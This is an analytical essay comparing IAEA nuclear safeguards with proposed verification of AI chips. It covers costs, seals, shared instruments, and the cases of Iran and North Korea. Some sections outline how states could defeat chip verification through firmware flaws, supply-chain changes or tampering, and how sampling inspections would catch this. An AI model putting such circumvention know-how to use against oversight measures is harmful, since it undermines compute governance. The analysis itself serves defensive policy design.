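
Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, which carries out safeguards inspections and analyses samples, lists an annual budget of $30 million and a staff of 160. Only 30 are qualified inspectors, while 40 are chemists in its two laboratories and 15 process data. That is $1 million per inspector, so most of the money must go on other staff, laboratories and administration. A plant layout that saves inspectors time therefore reduces only part of the cost.

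The IAEA's regular budget has grown little faster than inflation since the 1980s, according to Mayhew. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards, meanwhile, rose by 37 per cent between 2010 and 2024. If the safeguards budget only kept pace with inflation over that period, the money available for each unit of material fell by about 27 per cent:

1 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.73

Voluntary contributions from member states have made up some of the difference.

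Nobody appears to have published the full cost of safeguarding any single plant. The IAEA's annual implementation report gives inspection costs for each state, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, but the report is not public. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) is marked "For official use only". In that report, the IAEA told its board that the effort required of the agency was still increasing.

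### Who paid at Rokkasho

The IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator, JNFL, shared the cost of the safeguards project at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. Other governments provided experts, development work and some of the equipment through their support programmes for the IAEA. Japan had also paid for most of LASCAR, the forum that preceded the project.

Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the operator should carry the largest share of the burden of built-in safeguards. JNFL paid for much more than instruments. It built scale models of the extraction columns and the plutonium evaporator to work out how much plutonium the real equipment would hold while running. It also paid to cut the faulty sheaths out of the input tank.

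The IAEA could not have paid for all this from a budget that barely grows. Some of the measures LASCAR recommended cost more than its members had expected. The plant's remote location in northern Japan added to the cost. At a site within easy reach of Vienna, the IAEA could have relied more on visiting inspectors and less on unattended equipment.

Sharing instruments saved less than the IAEA had hoped. Proving that the shared data were genuine cost so much that Ehinger and Johnson think the IAEA might have spent less by owning the equipment.

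### Three years to pay for itself

Mayhew reports that when the IAEA began to consider large-scale unattended monitoring in the 1980s, it decided it could install a system if the savings from having fewer inspectors on site would cover the cost within three years.

The test makes early design more important. Suppose that a monitoring system would save $200,000 a year in inspectors' time, and would cost $500,000 in a new plant but $800,000 as a retrofit:

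$500,000 ÷ $200,000 a year = 2.5 years

$800,000 ÷ $200,000 a year = 4 years

The IAEA would install the system in the new plant but not in the old one, even though the retrofit would also save money if it lasted ten years. Three years is a short payback period compared with the life of a nuclear plant, but an agency with little spare money has good reason to want its money back quickly.

### The operator's missing incentive

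A plant's owner calculates what each design would cost to build and run over perhaps 50 years. Bjornard and colleagues pointed out that the owner has no motive to include the IAEA's costs.

Suppose that a better layout adds $2 million to the price of a plant. Each year it saves the owner $20,000 in staff time and the IAEA $80,000 in inspections. Ignoring inflation and interest, the results over 50 years would be:

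| | Extra building cost | Saving over 50 years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $2 million | $1 million | Loses $1 million |
| IAEA | None | $4 million | Gains $4 million |
| Both together | $2 million | $5 million | Gain $3 million |

The owner would reject the layout even though it saves money overall. The IAEA could in principle pay the owner the extra $2 million, but it would take 25 years to recover the money, far longer than the IAEA's test for monitoring equipment allows.

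Owners have some reason to care about how safeguards are designed, because they normally pay for the space, the staff who accompany inspectors and any slowdown in production, although some governments reimburse them. A designer can therefore persuade an owner to accept a layout that shortens shutdowns, but probably not one that mainly saves the IAEA a few trips.

### Has anyone measured the savings?

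Supporters of safeguards by design commonly say that it saves money. There is good evidence that retrofits can be expensive, as the IAEA found at Tokai. Former IAEA officials whom Mayhew quotes said that installing unattended monitoring in existing plants was costly, slow and disruptive for operators, and resulted in weaker safeguards.

But these accounts describe individual problems and don't establish how much early design saves on average. Bjornard and colleagues write of "potential" savings. They also reproduce a US Department of Energy graph in which decisions made by the end of conceptual design commit about 70 per cent of a project's lifetime cost. The graph is about large projects in general. It supports the case for considering safeguards early, but it doesn't measure what anyone saved by doing so.

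By 2012 many papers had already accepted safeguards by design as beneficial when the US government paid for a study of whether it made business sense for reactors, Seward, Wood and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of a Business Case for Safeguards by Design*, point out. Ten years later, NTI's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) found no evidence that anyone had systematically documented the savings from more efficient safeguards. (NTI is an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks.)

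A proper test of early safeguards planning would compare similar plants built with and without it. Tokai and Rokkasho are too different in size for this. Comparing inspection effort before and after a new design would not be enough either, because effort can fall for other reasons. Some of the IAEA's largest savings came from easing routine checks in states where it had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

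The published accounts are probably also biased towards early design, because reports on lessons learned mention expensive retrofits but not cable ducts that were installed early and never used. Early work can be wasted. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American laboratories developed and tested safeguards instruments at Barnwell, a large new reprocessing plant in South Carolina. The plant closed in 1983 without operating commercially, although Ehinger and Johnson say the work there advanced the technology considerably.

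Whether to provide for equipment in advance depends on how likely it is that someone will need it. If an opening in a wall costs $5,000 during design and $100,000 afterwards, it is worth including when the chance of needing it is above 5 per cent:

$5,000 ÷ $100,000 = 0.05

The claim is very plausible for cheap provisions that would be hard to add later, but much less certain for expensive instruments that may be obsolete before the plant opens.

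### The price of a location check

For AI chips, the lowest published cost estimate is for checking location with software alone. The think tank IAPS wrote in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that this would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The estimate looks low for a system that governments would rely on. If it needed 500 landmark servers around the world, $1 million would leave only $2,000 for each of them over several years, before paying any staff. Following up alarms would cost extra. A system covering a million chips might cause about 36 unnecessary visits a year, on the assumptions used earlier for false alarms. If each visit cost $20,000 (an assumption), the bill would be

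36 × $20,000 = $720,000 a year

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of pings and of physical inspections and how many diverted chips each method could be expected to detect. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET also expects pings to cope better as the number of chips grows.

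This strongly supports using pings first, but the ten million scenarios show only that the ranking holds across the range of assumptions the researchers chose. Nobody has yet run such a system against real smugglers on a large scale.

The number of chips detected per dollar also doesn't measure deterrence or the value of inspections in finding out who moved the chips, both of which a government would want to know.

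The method that finds more diverted chips per dollar can still miss too many. Suppose that pings find 1,000 diverted chips for $1 million, while inspections find 5,000 for $10 million. Pings find twice as many per dollar, but if spending more on them would not reveal the other 4,000, a government that wants to find those chips still has to pay for inspections.

### What would features inside the chip cost?

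An AI chip is expensive enough that even a small change in sales or performance can matter more than the cost of a location check. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 chips of the H100 class at $42.5 million, which is $25,000 each. At the lower price, the whole IAPS estimate equals the revenue from 40 chips:

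$1,000,000 ÷ $25,000 = 40

If a location check drove away more than a few dozen sales, the lost revenue would exceed the cost of the check.

The cost of flexHEG's secure enclosure is much harder to estimate, because nobody had made one by April 2026. Petrie and colleagues also want all parties to be able to monitor the enclosures' supply chain, which would presumably add to the price.

There are better clues to the loss of performance. The security blocks in Petrie's off-switch might take up between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of a chip's transistors. If performance fell in proportion, the owner of a million chips would need roughly 5,000 to 25,000 more to do the same work:

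5,000 × $25,000 = $125 million

25,000 × $25,000 = $625 million

This is only a rough guide, since a designer might make the chip slightly larger instead.

Some enclosures would also destroy the chip if they detected tampering. If one in a thousand did so by mistake each year, the owner of a million chips would lose 1,000 a year, worth $25 million. A mistake would cost less if the enclosure only erased the chip's secret keys, because the chip could still compute, but it could no longer be used to prove anything about itself.

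Delay could be more expensive than any of these. A company that sells a million chips a year at $25,000 each takes in about $2.1 billion a month. If new security circuits delayed a product by one month, the company would receive that revenue later, and would lose some of it if customers bought a competitor's chip.

### Who would pay for verification in chips?

The Chip Security Act would put the main burden on exporters. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, stresses that companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are. Companies could pass some of the cost on to their customers. The government would still have to pay for investigating chips that fail a check, and the bill's benefits to national security would not appear in any company's accounts. Chip designers would then lack a financial incentive to build in safeguards, much as the owners of nuclear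 plants do.

Customers are more willing to pay for verification when they need it themselves. At West Valley in New York, the first reprocessing plant that the IAEA inspected, power companies usually used independent agents to check the operator's measurements, because the final payment depended on how much material the plant recovered from their fuel. The IAEA based its own procedures on these commercial checks.

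Demand from cloud customers likewise gave Nvidia a reason to develop attestation without a government order. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location reports could also help buyers if they made it easier to comply with export controls. Customers seem less likely to pay extra for an off-switch that somebody else controls.

### A million chips, one mistake

Chip designers can spread design costs over far more units than reactor designers can, which gives them a large advantage. Suppose verification features cost $10 million to design in either industry. A company that sells ten reactors would have to recover $1 million from each, while one that sells a million chips would have to recover $10 from each, or 0.04 per cent of the price. Even a $1 billion design effort would add only $1,000 to the cost of each chip.

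Inspections don't become cheaper in the same way, because somebody has to travel to every site. If the million chips are in 1,000 data centres and a visit costs $20,000, one round of inspections costs

1,000 × $20,000 = $20 million

That is twice the design cost, and the inspectors would have to come back. If a built-in check works, it therefore seems cheaper.

The advantage disappears if someone finds a serious flaw after the chips have been sold. Correcting a badly placed camera bracket at ten reactors might cost a few million dollars. A flaw in a chip's firmware may be even cheaper to correct, because the company can send every owner an update. But if the flaw is in the circuits, an update may not help, and the same flaw is in all million chips. Replacing them would cost

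1,000,000 × $25,000 = $25 billion

or 2,500 times the original design cost.

Governments are unlikely to order chips to be replaced because of a faulty location check. They could go back to inspecting data centres instead. Four rounds of inspections a year for four years would cost $320 million, which is 32 times the design cost but far less than the cost of new chips.

A flaw in an off-switch could be much worse, because it might permanently disable chips that their owners were using legally, and inspections would not restore them. A 1 per cent chance of losing all the chips would mean an expected loss of $250 per chip, 25 times what each buyer paid for the design. The buyers would bear that loss unless the law or the sales contract provided otherwise.

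## Can equipment be trusted when the inspected party holds it?

A flaw in verification hardware is expensive even when it is accidental. But the owner of a nuclear plant or data centre may also look for flaws to exploit, and usually has plenty of time to do so, because the equipment is in the owner's building and inspectors visit only occasionally. A state that wants to cheat can have its own laboratories help with the search. Since the 1960s, the IAEA has mostly tried to make tampering hard to hide rather than impossible.

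### How a seal works

The IAEA's traditional metal seal is about the size of a coin. An inspector passes a wire around the item to be sealed, brings the ends into the seal and snaps the cap shut. The IAEA has already photographed the random scratches and smears of solder inside. On a later visit, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare it with the photographs. With a newer type of seal, inspectors can do this comparison on site. According to IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022), the agency verified about 27,900 seals of all types in 2021.

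The 2011 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* points out that seals provide no physical protection. Inspectors also have to examine the wire and the container, because someone could cut through the back of the container and weld it up again without breaking the seal. For some containers, the IAEA uses a laser to map the cracks, pits and dents in the surface, and compares the result with an earlier map.

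An electronic seal also records when someone opened it. It sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and logs the time and duration of any interruption. If someone opens the seal's housing, it erases the secret keys it uses to sign its data, so it can no longer produce a believable record. A backup battery that lasts about ten years ensures that the seal always has enough power to erase the keys.

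The IAEA protects cameras and detectors with tamper-evident enclosures and signed data. A signature shows that a reading came from a particular instrument and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the instrument had a clear view. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the underwater cameras in the unloading bays are therefore also used to confirm that nobody is shielding the radiation detectors.

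### Tests, cross-checks and visits

Before the IAEA approves a seal or an unattended monitoring system, an independent body looks for weaknesses in it. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) explains that a bad result can require a lot of time and money, or keep the IAEA from ever using the device. Developers therefore have good reason to arrange these tests early.

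Critics writing in Disarmament Diplomacy complained that the IAEA had long adopted American seals developed for domestic use, including the metal one. Staff at US national laboratories replied that they had modified the seals first, but the critics examined them and found only very minor changes. A seal's origin matters because a domestic security system helps a plant's owner catch thieves and dishonest employees, whereas an IAEA seal has to work when the owner and the government are the ones cheating.

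Comparing several instruments can make up for weak protection of any one of them. At WAK, a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe that ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The charts had no protection against tampering by the operator, but to fake a transfer of liquid, the operator would have had to falsify several charts so that they agreed. Ehinger and Johnson think this would have taken great effort. Digital records need signatures partly because a single program could alter all of them at once.

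Inspectors also return at short notice, take their own samples and compare their findings with the recorded data. Ehinger and Johnson write that the most valuable resource at Rokkasho, despite all its expensive electronics, was the observations of well-trained inspectors in the plant.

### Sharing instruments at Rokkasho

At Rokkasho, the IAEA and the Japanese inspectorate shared most of the equipment to save money and space, and JNFL, the operator, used some of it too. All three use the system that measures plutonium left in the cladding. On each line, two of the cameras that can read the numbers on fuel assemblies belong to JNFL, and their pictures had no authentication.

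Sharing an instrument creates a risk of altered data, and it can also let the operator copy the inspectors' measurement into its declaration. Suppose the inspectors' gauge shows 49 kilograms of plutonium in a tank. If the operator sees that figure before making its declaration, it can declare 49 kilograms, and comparing the two figures no longer tests the declaration. Johnson and Ehinger therefore advise that neither the operator nor the state should normally receive the IAEA's data until the operator has made its declaration. In 2009 the IAEA automated this exchange. The operator or state authority sends an encrypted declaration, and the system releases the IAEA's data only after a computer has checked the file.

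The IAEA also had to consider whether the Japanese state might use its knowledge of the shared equipment to help the operator cheat. This was awkward because the state was a partner in the project and had paid for part of it. But a safeguards system that assumed the state was honest would have had little purpose. For unattended instruments, Johnson and Ehinger wanted as much confidence in the data as banks and intelligence agencies expect.

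Engineers had to add most of the authentication at Rokkasho late, which made it expensive. Possible remedies included sealed enclosures, protected cable ducts, encryption, delayed access to data and portable devices for testing cables. Johnson and Ehinger give no figure for the extra cost, but they believe that early talks with the equipment's developers and proper testing would have avoided much of the work.

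After this experience, Ehinger and Johnson "highly recommended" that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible. They accept that some sharing will always be necessary because space is limited. National authorities were still providing cameras for joint use with the IAEA in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

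A verification feature inside an AI chip is an extreme case of shared equipment, because the same chip does both the owner's work and the inspectors'. Under the advice from Rokkasho, a separate device would be preferable.

### Can the host trust the inspectors' device?

The host also has reasons to distrust inspection equipment. Johnson and Ehinger say that inspectors' computers should have no physical connection to a plant's operating systems, to avoid any risk of interference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that devices for monitoring the cables or power supply in a data centre could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, which China also fears from American chips.

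This conflict is especially difficult in inspections of nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a warhead, but a full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. American and Soviet negotiators largely avoided the problem by limiting missiles and other delivery vehicles, which are easier to count. The United States, Russia and the IAEA later tried to solve it by working on suitable equipment in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway began a joint project with the same aim in 2007.

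The equipment consists of a radiation detector and an "information barrier", electronics that process the measurement and display only a yes or a no, for example as a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the device isn't secretly storing the full measurement, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't rigged the light to show green every time. If the two sides design the device together, both know what should be inside it, and they only have to check whether a particular copy matches the design.

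They can answer that by making several copies and choosing among them at random. Suppose that the host supplies ten. The inspectors choose one to use on the warhead and three to take home and dismantle. (They cannot take the one that measured the warhead, because it might contain secrets.) If the host has rigged two of the ten, the chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and dismantle only good ones is

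(2 ÷ 10) × (6 ÷ 9) ≈ 13 per cent

If the host rigs two copies, the inspectors have a 53 per cent chance of dismantling at least one of them and exposing the fraud. Rigging one copy, or more than two, would give the host a lower chance of success. The host can protect itself in the same way, by taking apart copies that the inspectors have handled.

Neither project led to inspections under a treaty, so the method has not been tested against a government with a strong reason to cheat. But it would suit a monitor on a data centre's cables quite well. Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices that are the same for every country, with published designs that all parties have examined or developed together. The host could scan the devices, take a few apart, watch the factory that makes them and keep them off the internet.

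Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that states could tolerate such risks in AI because they had accepted inspectors and instruments close to sensitive nuclear sites. This precedent is encouraging, but its relevance to AI depends on how close the instruments come. An IAEA camera in a reactor hall records fuel movements, whereas a monitor inside an AI chip could read the model itself.

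### Why AI chips are hard to secure against a state

Researchers with physical access have defeated the security features of commercial processors from several leading companies. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, list this first among six reasons to doubt the security features of AI chips. Most of these reasons apply less to the IAEA's own equipment.

| Difficulty with AI chips | Comparison with IAEA equipment |
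|---|---|
| Security features have a mixed record | Critics have found fault with some seals too |
| Designers seldom ask leading outside experts to attack their products | Seals and unattended systems need an independent assessment |
| Security can reduce speed or delay a product's release | A seal or camera has no other job to do |
| Verifiers may not trust the designer or the factory | The IAEA chooses its equipment, though the host may distrust it |
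| The owner controls the building and the network | The same problem exists |
| Engineers usually cannot repair flaws in the circuits after manufacture | Inspectors can replace a seal or a camera |

Some devices have become harder to tamper with. Apple, for example, has made it much harder to remove the restrictions on an up-to-date iPhone. But companies that pay outsiders to report flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical ones. That is the price of four AI chips at $25,000 each, and the same flaw might be worth far more to a government.

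Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around on-chip verification without a major effort to improve it, possibly including replacing millions of chips. They allow that existing features might be secure enough. Their main alternative is separate devices, which engineers can design for security alone. Ehinger and Johnson reached much the same conclusion at Rokkasho, and the agreement is more persuasive because the two groups worked on such different equipment.

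### Open designs and secret ones

Chip companies keep most of their designs secret to protect them from competitors, so a foreign inspectorate would have to take the company's word that a security feature works as described and does nothing else. If the design were public, specialists in every country could look for flaws and hidden functions. Publication would also help attackers, but a state can learn a good deal about a secret chip by examining one. Secrecy is therefore a weak defence against states, which are the opponents treaty verification has to consider, and it makes the chip harder for inspectors and independent specialists to check.

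Some of this benefit is possible without publishing the design of a whole AI chip. Ansari notes that the designers of flexHEG, the proposed system with a separate guarantee processor, recommend basing that processor on open security designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. A small, single-purpose processor is also easier to examine than a chip with 80 billion transistors.

An open design still doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Inspectors would have to scan finished chips and compare the circuits with the published plans. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the unsolved research problems. They propose starting with simple, widely examined designs for the security features. Chip companies would then have to adopt those designs in their leading products.

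### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Since nobody can guarantee that a chip is tamper-proof, Ansari argues for a more modest standard, which he takes from the IAEA. Protection only has to make cheating more expensive than obeying the rules for companies that want to avoid licence fees and for well-funded non-state groups. Against a state, it has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Ansari accepts that a state laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip, but thinks repeating the work on thousands would be economically implausible.

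This standard is sensible for attacks on individual chips, but it works less well for a flaw in firmware, which might let an owner unlock every chip of the same model without leaving a mark on any of them. Ansari discusses such attacks mainly as a problem with commercial companies and believes existing techniques can deal with them in principle. A state could also use such attacks, and would probably be better than a company at finding the flaws.

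He considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from a state. Someone could make a hidden change in the design or at the factory that would affect every chip in a production run. The casings would be intact because the change was made before they were closed, so inspectors looking for signs of tampering would find none. They would need to compare the circuits with an approved design.

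Inspectors may also discover tampering too late. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites, an average of between two and three per site, so a broken metal seal might go unnoticed for months. That delay can be acceptable for used fuel, because a state still has to extract the plutonium and build a weapon. But a large training run can finish in months, and the developer can then copy the model. For chips, seals that report an opening immediately would therefore be much more useful than seals that inspectors have to check in person.

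### Who would look at millions of chips?

Evidence is useful only if someone looks for it. One estimate that Baker and colleagues cite is that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. If each had its own seal, and inspectors checked them at the rate the IAEA achieved in 2021, the work would take

4,000,000 ÷ 27,900 ≈ 143 years

Sealing whole servers, with eight chips in each, would cut the same work to about 18 years, which is still far too long. No international inspectorate for chips exists, and the IAEA could hardly take on the job with its current budget.

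Inspectors would have to rely on random samples, which can achieve a surprising amount. Suppose that a country has a million registered chips and has tampered with 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a secret training run. If inspectors test 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one bad chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The result depends on the share of bad chips and barely on the total number. With 10 million chips, of which 100,000 were bad, a sample of 300 would work just as well. If the test detected tampering only half the time, inspectors would need about 600 chips. If examining a chip destroyed it, a sample of 300 would cost $7.5 million at $25,000 per chip.

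But a country would probably not scatter its altered chips, because a training run needs them close together. Suppose that the million chips are spread equally over 1,000 data centres, and that the 10,000 bad ones fill ten of these. How the inspectors choose their 300 chips now makes an enormous difference:

| Inspection plan | Chips tested | Chance of finding a bad chip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 chips at each of 10 data centres | 300 | About 10 per cent |
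| 1 chip at each of 300 data centres | 300 | About 97 per cent |

Most of the cost is therefore in the visits. At the earlier assumption of $20,000 per visit, 300 visits would cost $6 million. If each took two inspectors three days, including travel, a yearly round would need 1,800 inspector-days. In 2021 about 280 IAEA inspectors spent 14,600 days in the field, or about 52 days each. At that rate, the round would occupy about 35 inspectors, an eighth of the IAEA's number.

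Sampling works much less well against small violations. If a country altered only 100 chips and kept them in one data centre, inspectors would have to visit 950 of the 1,000 sites for a 95 per cent chance of reaching the right one. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of chips for months, which is roughly the scale at which sampling becomes practical. Inspectors also have to sample from a complete list, because random checks on registered chips would never find altered ones that a country had left off the register.

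Honest repairs would complicate inspections because data-centre staff have to open servers to replace failed parts, and inspectors cannot attend every time. The IAEA's electronic seals offer a partial solution, since an operator's staff may attach them as long as inspectors verify each seal before anyone removes it. A similar rule could let technicians reseal a server after a repair, with the seal recording when they had opened it. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the repair was genuine.

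### One piece of evidence among many

The IAEA judges a state by comparing its declarations with the agency's own inspection results and with other information, including satellite images and trade data, rather than by relying on a single seal. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, credits this constant comparison with making the agency functional. If a seal is damaged, inspectors have reason to measure the material again and check the camera records, and they may well find an innocent explanation.

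For many states, the IAEA also estimates how long each possible route to a weapon would take, and it inspects the short routes through sensitive material most intensively. An inspectorate for chips could likewise visit the data centres with the largest and fastest clusters more often than its random sample required.

Baker and colleagues propose a comparable mixture of evidence for AI. Besides features in the chips, they would use monitors on network cables, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Suppose that three of these each had a 50 per cent chance of revealing a violation. If they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

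1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent

These methods would overlap in practice, since whistleblowers and interviews both depend on employees who are willing to talk, and a data centre that nobody knows about would have neither cable monitors nor sensors. Even so, a country would have to evade detection by people as well as by machines. The methods that rely on people also need little new technology, so governments could start using them while engineers work on the chips.

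Comparing evidence takes time and human judgement. An enclosure that disabled its chip at the first sign of intrusion would act before an inspector could find out whether the cause was an attack, a clumsy repair or a faulty sensor.

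## Will host states accept controls designed abroad?

A host state that no longer wants monitoring equipment can order the inspectors to remove it, without having to tamper with it. Japan, Brazil, Iran and North Korea have all agreed to IAEA monitoring of plants that could make material for weapons. Japan accepts unusually extensive monitoring, Brazil bargained over what inspectors could see, Iran ended most of its cooperation in stages, and North Korea cut the seals and expelled the inspectors.

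### Two states that wanted their plants

Japan had good reason to accept dense monitoring at Rokkasho. No other country without nuclear weapons has a reprocessing plant of commercial size, and in 1988 the United States gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* puts the plant's cost at $20 billion by 2005. After spending that much, the government would want to avoid a dispute with the IAEA that kept the plant closed. Japan had also helped to shape the monitoring by paying for most of the forum that preceded it, and its own inspectors share the instruments.

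In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, using centrifuges designed by its navy. The IAEA wanted a clear view of the centrifuges, which the Arms Control Association described as consistent with the agency's requirements elsewhere. Brazil said the machines used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which gave them a commercial advantage it had to protect. It reportedly feared that two hours' notice of a visit would not give its staff time to cover the sensitive parts.

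In April 2004 Brazil barred inspectors from seeing much of the plant. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005), the inspectors returned on 19 October and reportedly saw pipes and valves, but not other parts of the centrifuges. On 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, announced an agreement in principle. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could screen the bearings in the first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules, presumably so that the casings would hide the bearings. The IAEA also planned extra surveillance where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

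This was a sensible trade, because inspectors at an enrichment plant need to see the pipes much more than the bearings. But *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (Science, 2004) warned during the talks that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. There were also rumours that Brazil was hiding the origin of its design, which might have come covertly from Germany or Pakistan. Inspectors who accept a screen cannot confirm where the design came from, but they can still check what the plant does with its uranium.

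### Iran withdraws in stages

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted much more than ordinary safeguards, including the online enrichment monitor at Natanz, in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. According to the Congressional Research Service, official reports found that Iran was meeting its commitments until July 2019, when it began to exceed the deal's limits.

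In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures but let the equipment keep running. Under the arrangement described in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), inspectors serviced the equipment every three months, and the recordings were to stay in Iran under seal until Iran resumed its commitments, which it never did. The case suggests a weakness in the proposal to keep an AI developer's training logs on site, because an owner who holds the logs may refuse to release them once the agreement breaks down.

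On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran over possible undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would remove 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. More than 40 other cameras stayed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

Iran also kept admitting inspectors to its enrichment plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Ordinary safeguards on declared material therefore continued for three years after Iran removed the additional equipment.

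### A rule that Iran dropped twice

Iran was less consistent about early design information. It accepted modified Code 3.1, the rule requiring this information, in February 2003, stopped applying it in March 2007, resumed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal and stopped again in February 2021. The Congressional Research Service points out that a state may not suspend the rule unilaterally. Yet in 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser found it difficult to conclude that withholding design information in itself breached Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran is the only country with comprehensive safeguards and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the rule.

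On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to establish a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began attacking Iran and the IAEA cancelled the visit. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, or whether it contained any uranium. If Iran had followed modified Code 3.1, the IAEA would have received the design when Iran decided to build the plant.

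### After the bombing

The United States joined the attacks on 22 June 2025, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared that agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted another resolution. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026.

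In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years (FDD, *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November the IAEA suggested that inspectors return gradually (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

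Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Iranian state media outlet Press TV. Iran has also argued that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The IAEA answers that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

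The IAEA has the better legal argument, but Iran's fear is easy to understand. The attacks of June 2025 affected at least seven declared Iranian facilities that had held nuclear material. The attackers had their own intelligence and did not need Iran's declarations to find them. Even so, a government that fears an attack may hesitate to give foreigners a list of its largest data centres.

Inspectors have kept returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant. Russia supplies its fuel, as Boyer (2014) notes in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, and insists on inspections to meet the terms of its cooperation agreement with Iran. The IAEA went there in June and September 2026, although an attack that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Iran accepted inspections as a condition from a supplier it still needed, while keeping the same inspectors out of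 its other facilities.

### North Korea cuts the seals

North Korea's dispute with the IAEA began almost as soon as inspections did. In 1992 the country declared its plutonium, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested it had more. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out the core's history. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency has never been able to confirm that the original declaration was complete.

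In October 1994 the United States agreed to arrange for North Korea to receive new reactors with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. In return, North Korea froze its existing programme and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. Eight years later, American officials said that North Korea had admitted having a secret enrichment programme. The consortium building the new reactors suspended deliveries of fuel oil from December 2002, and on 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its facilities.

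North Korea began cutting seals on 21 December, according to an IAEA press release (2002), although the later fact sheet gives 22 December. Its officials covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while inspectors watched. According to an IAEA account, the inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from all 15 cameras. The inspectors were due to leave on 31 December. The IAEA returned in 2007 under a new agreement, but North Korea ended all cooperation in April 2009.

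### What a removal reveals

A state cannot remove an IAEA camera without the agency noticing. The order in which North Korea removed IAEA seals also showed other governments almost immediately which material was at risk. It broke the seals at the reactor first, then removed those on a pond that held some 8,000 used fuel rods, which the IAEA (2002) warned at the time contained "a significant amount of plutonium".

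The Security Council expressed its concern in April 2003, but North Korea carried out its first reported nuclear test in October 2006, almost four years after it had cut the seals. The monitoring had given other governments a warning and plenty of time to act, but they did not find a way to stop the programme.

Inspectors can recover some kinds of lost knowledge more easily than others. If Iran let them back in, they could measure its remaining uranium again, although some of it may be under rubble. At 60 per cent enrichment, the stock from June 2025 would contain

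440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

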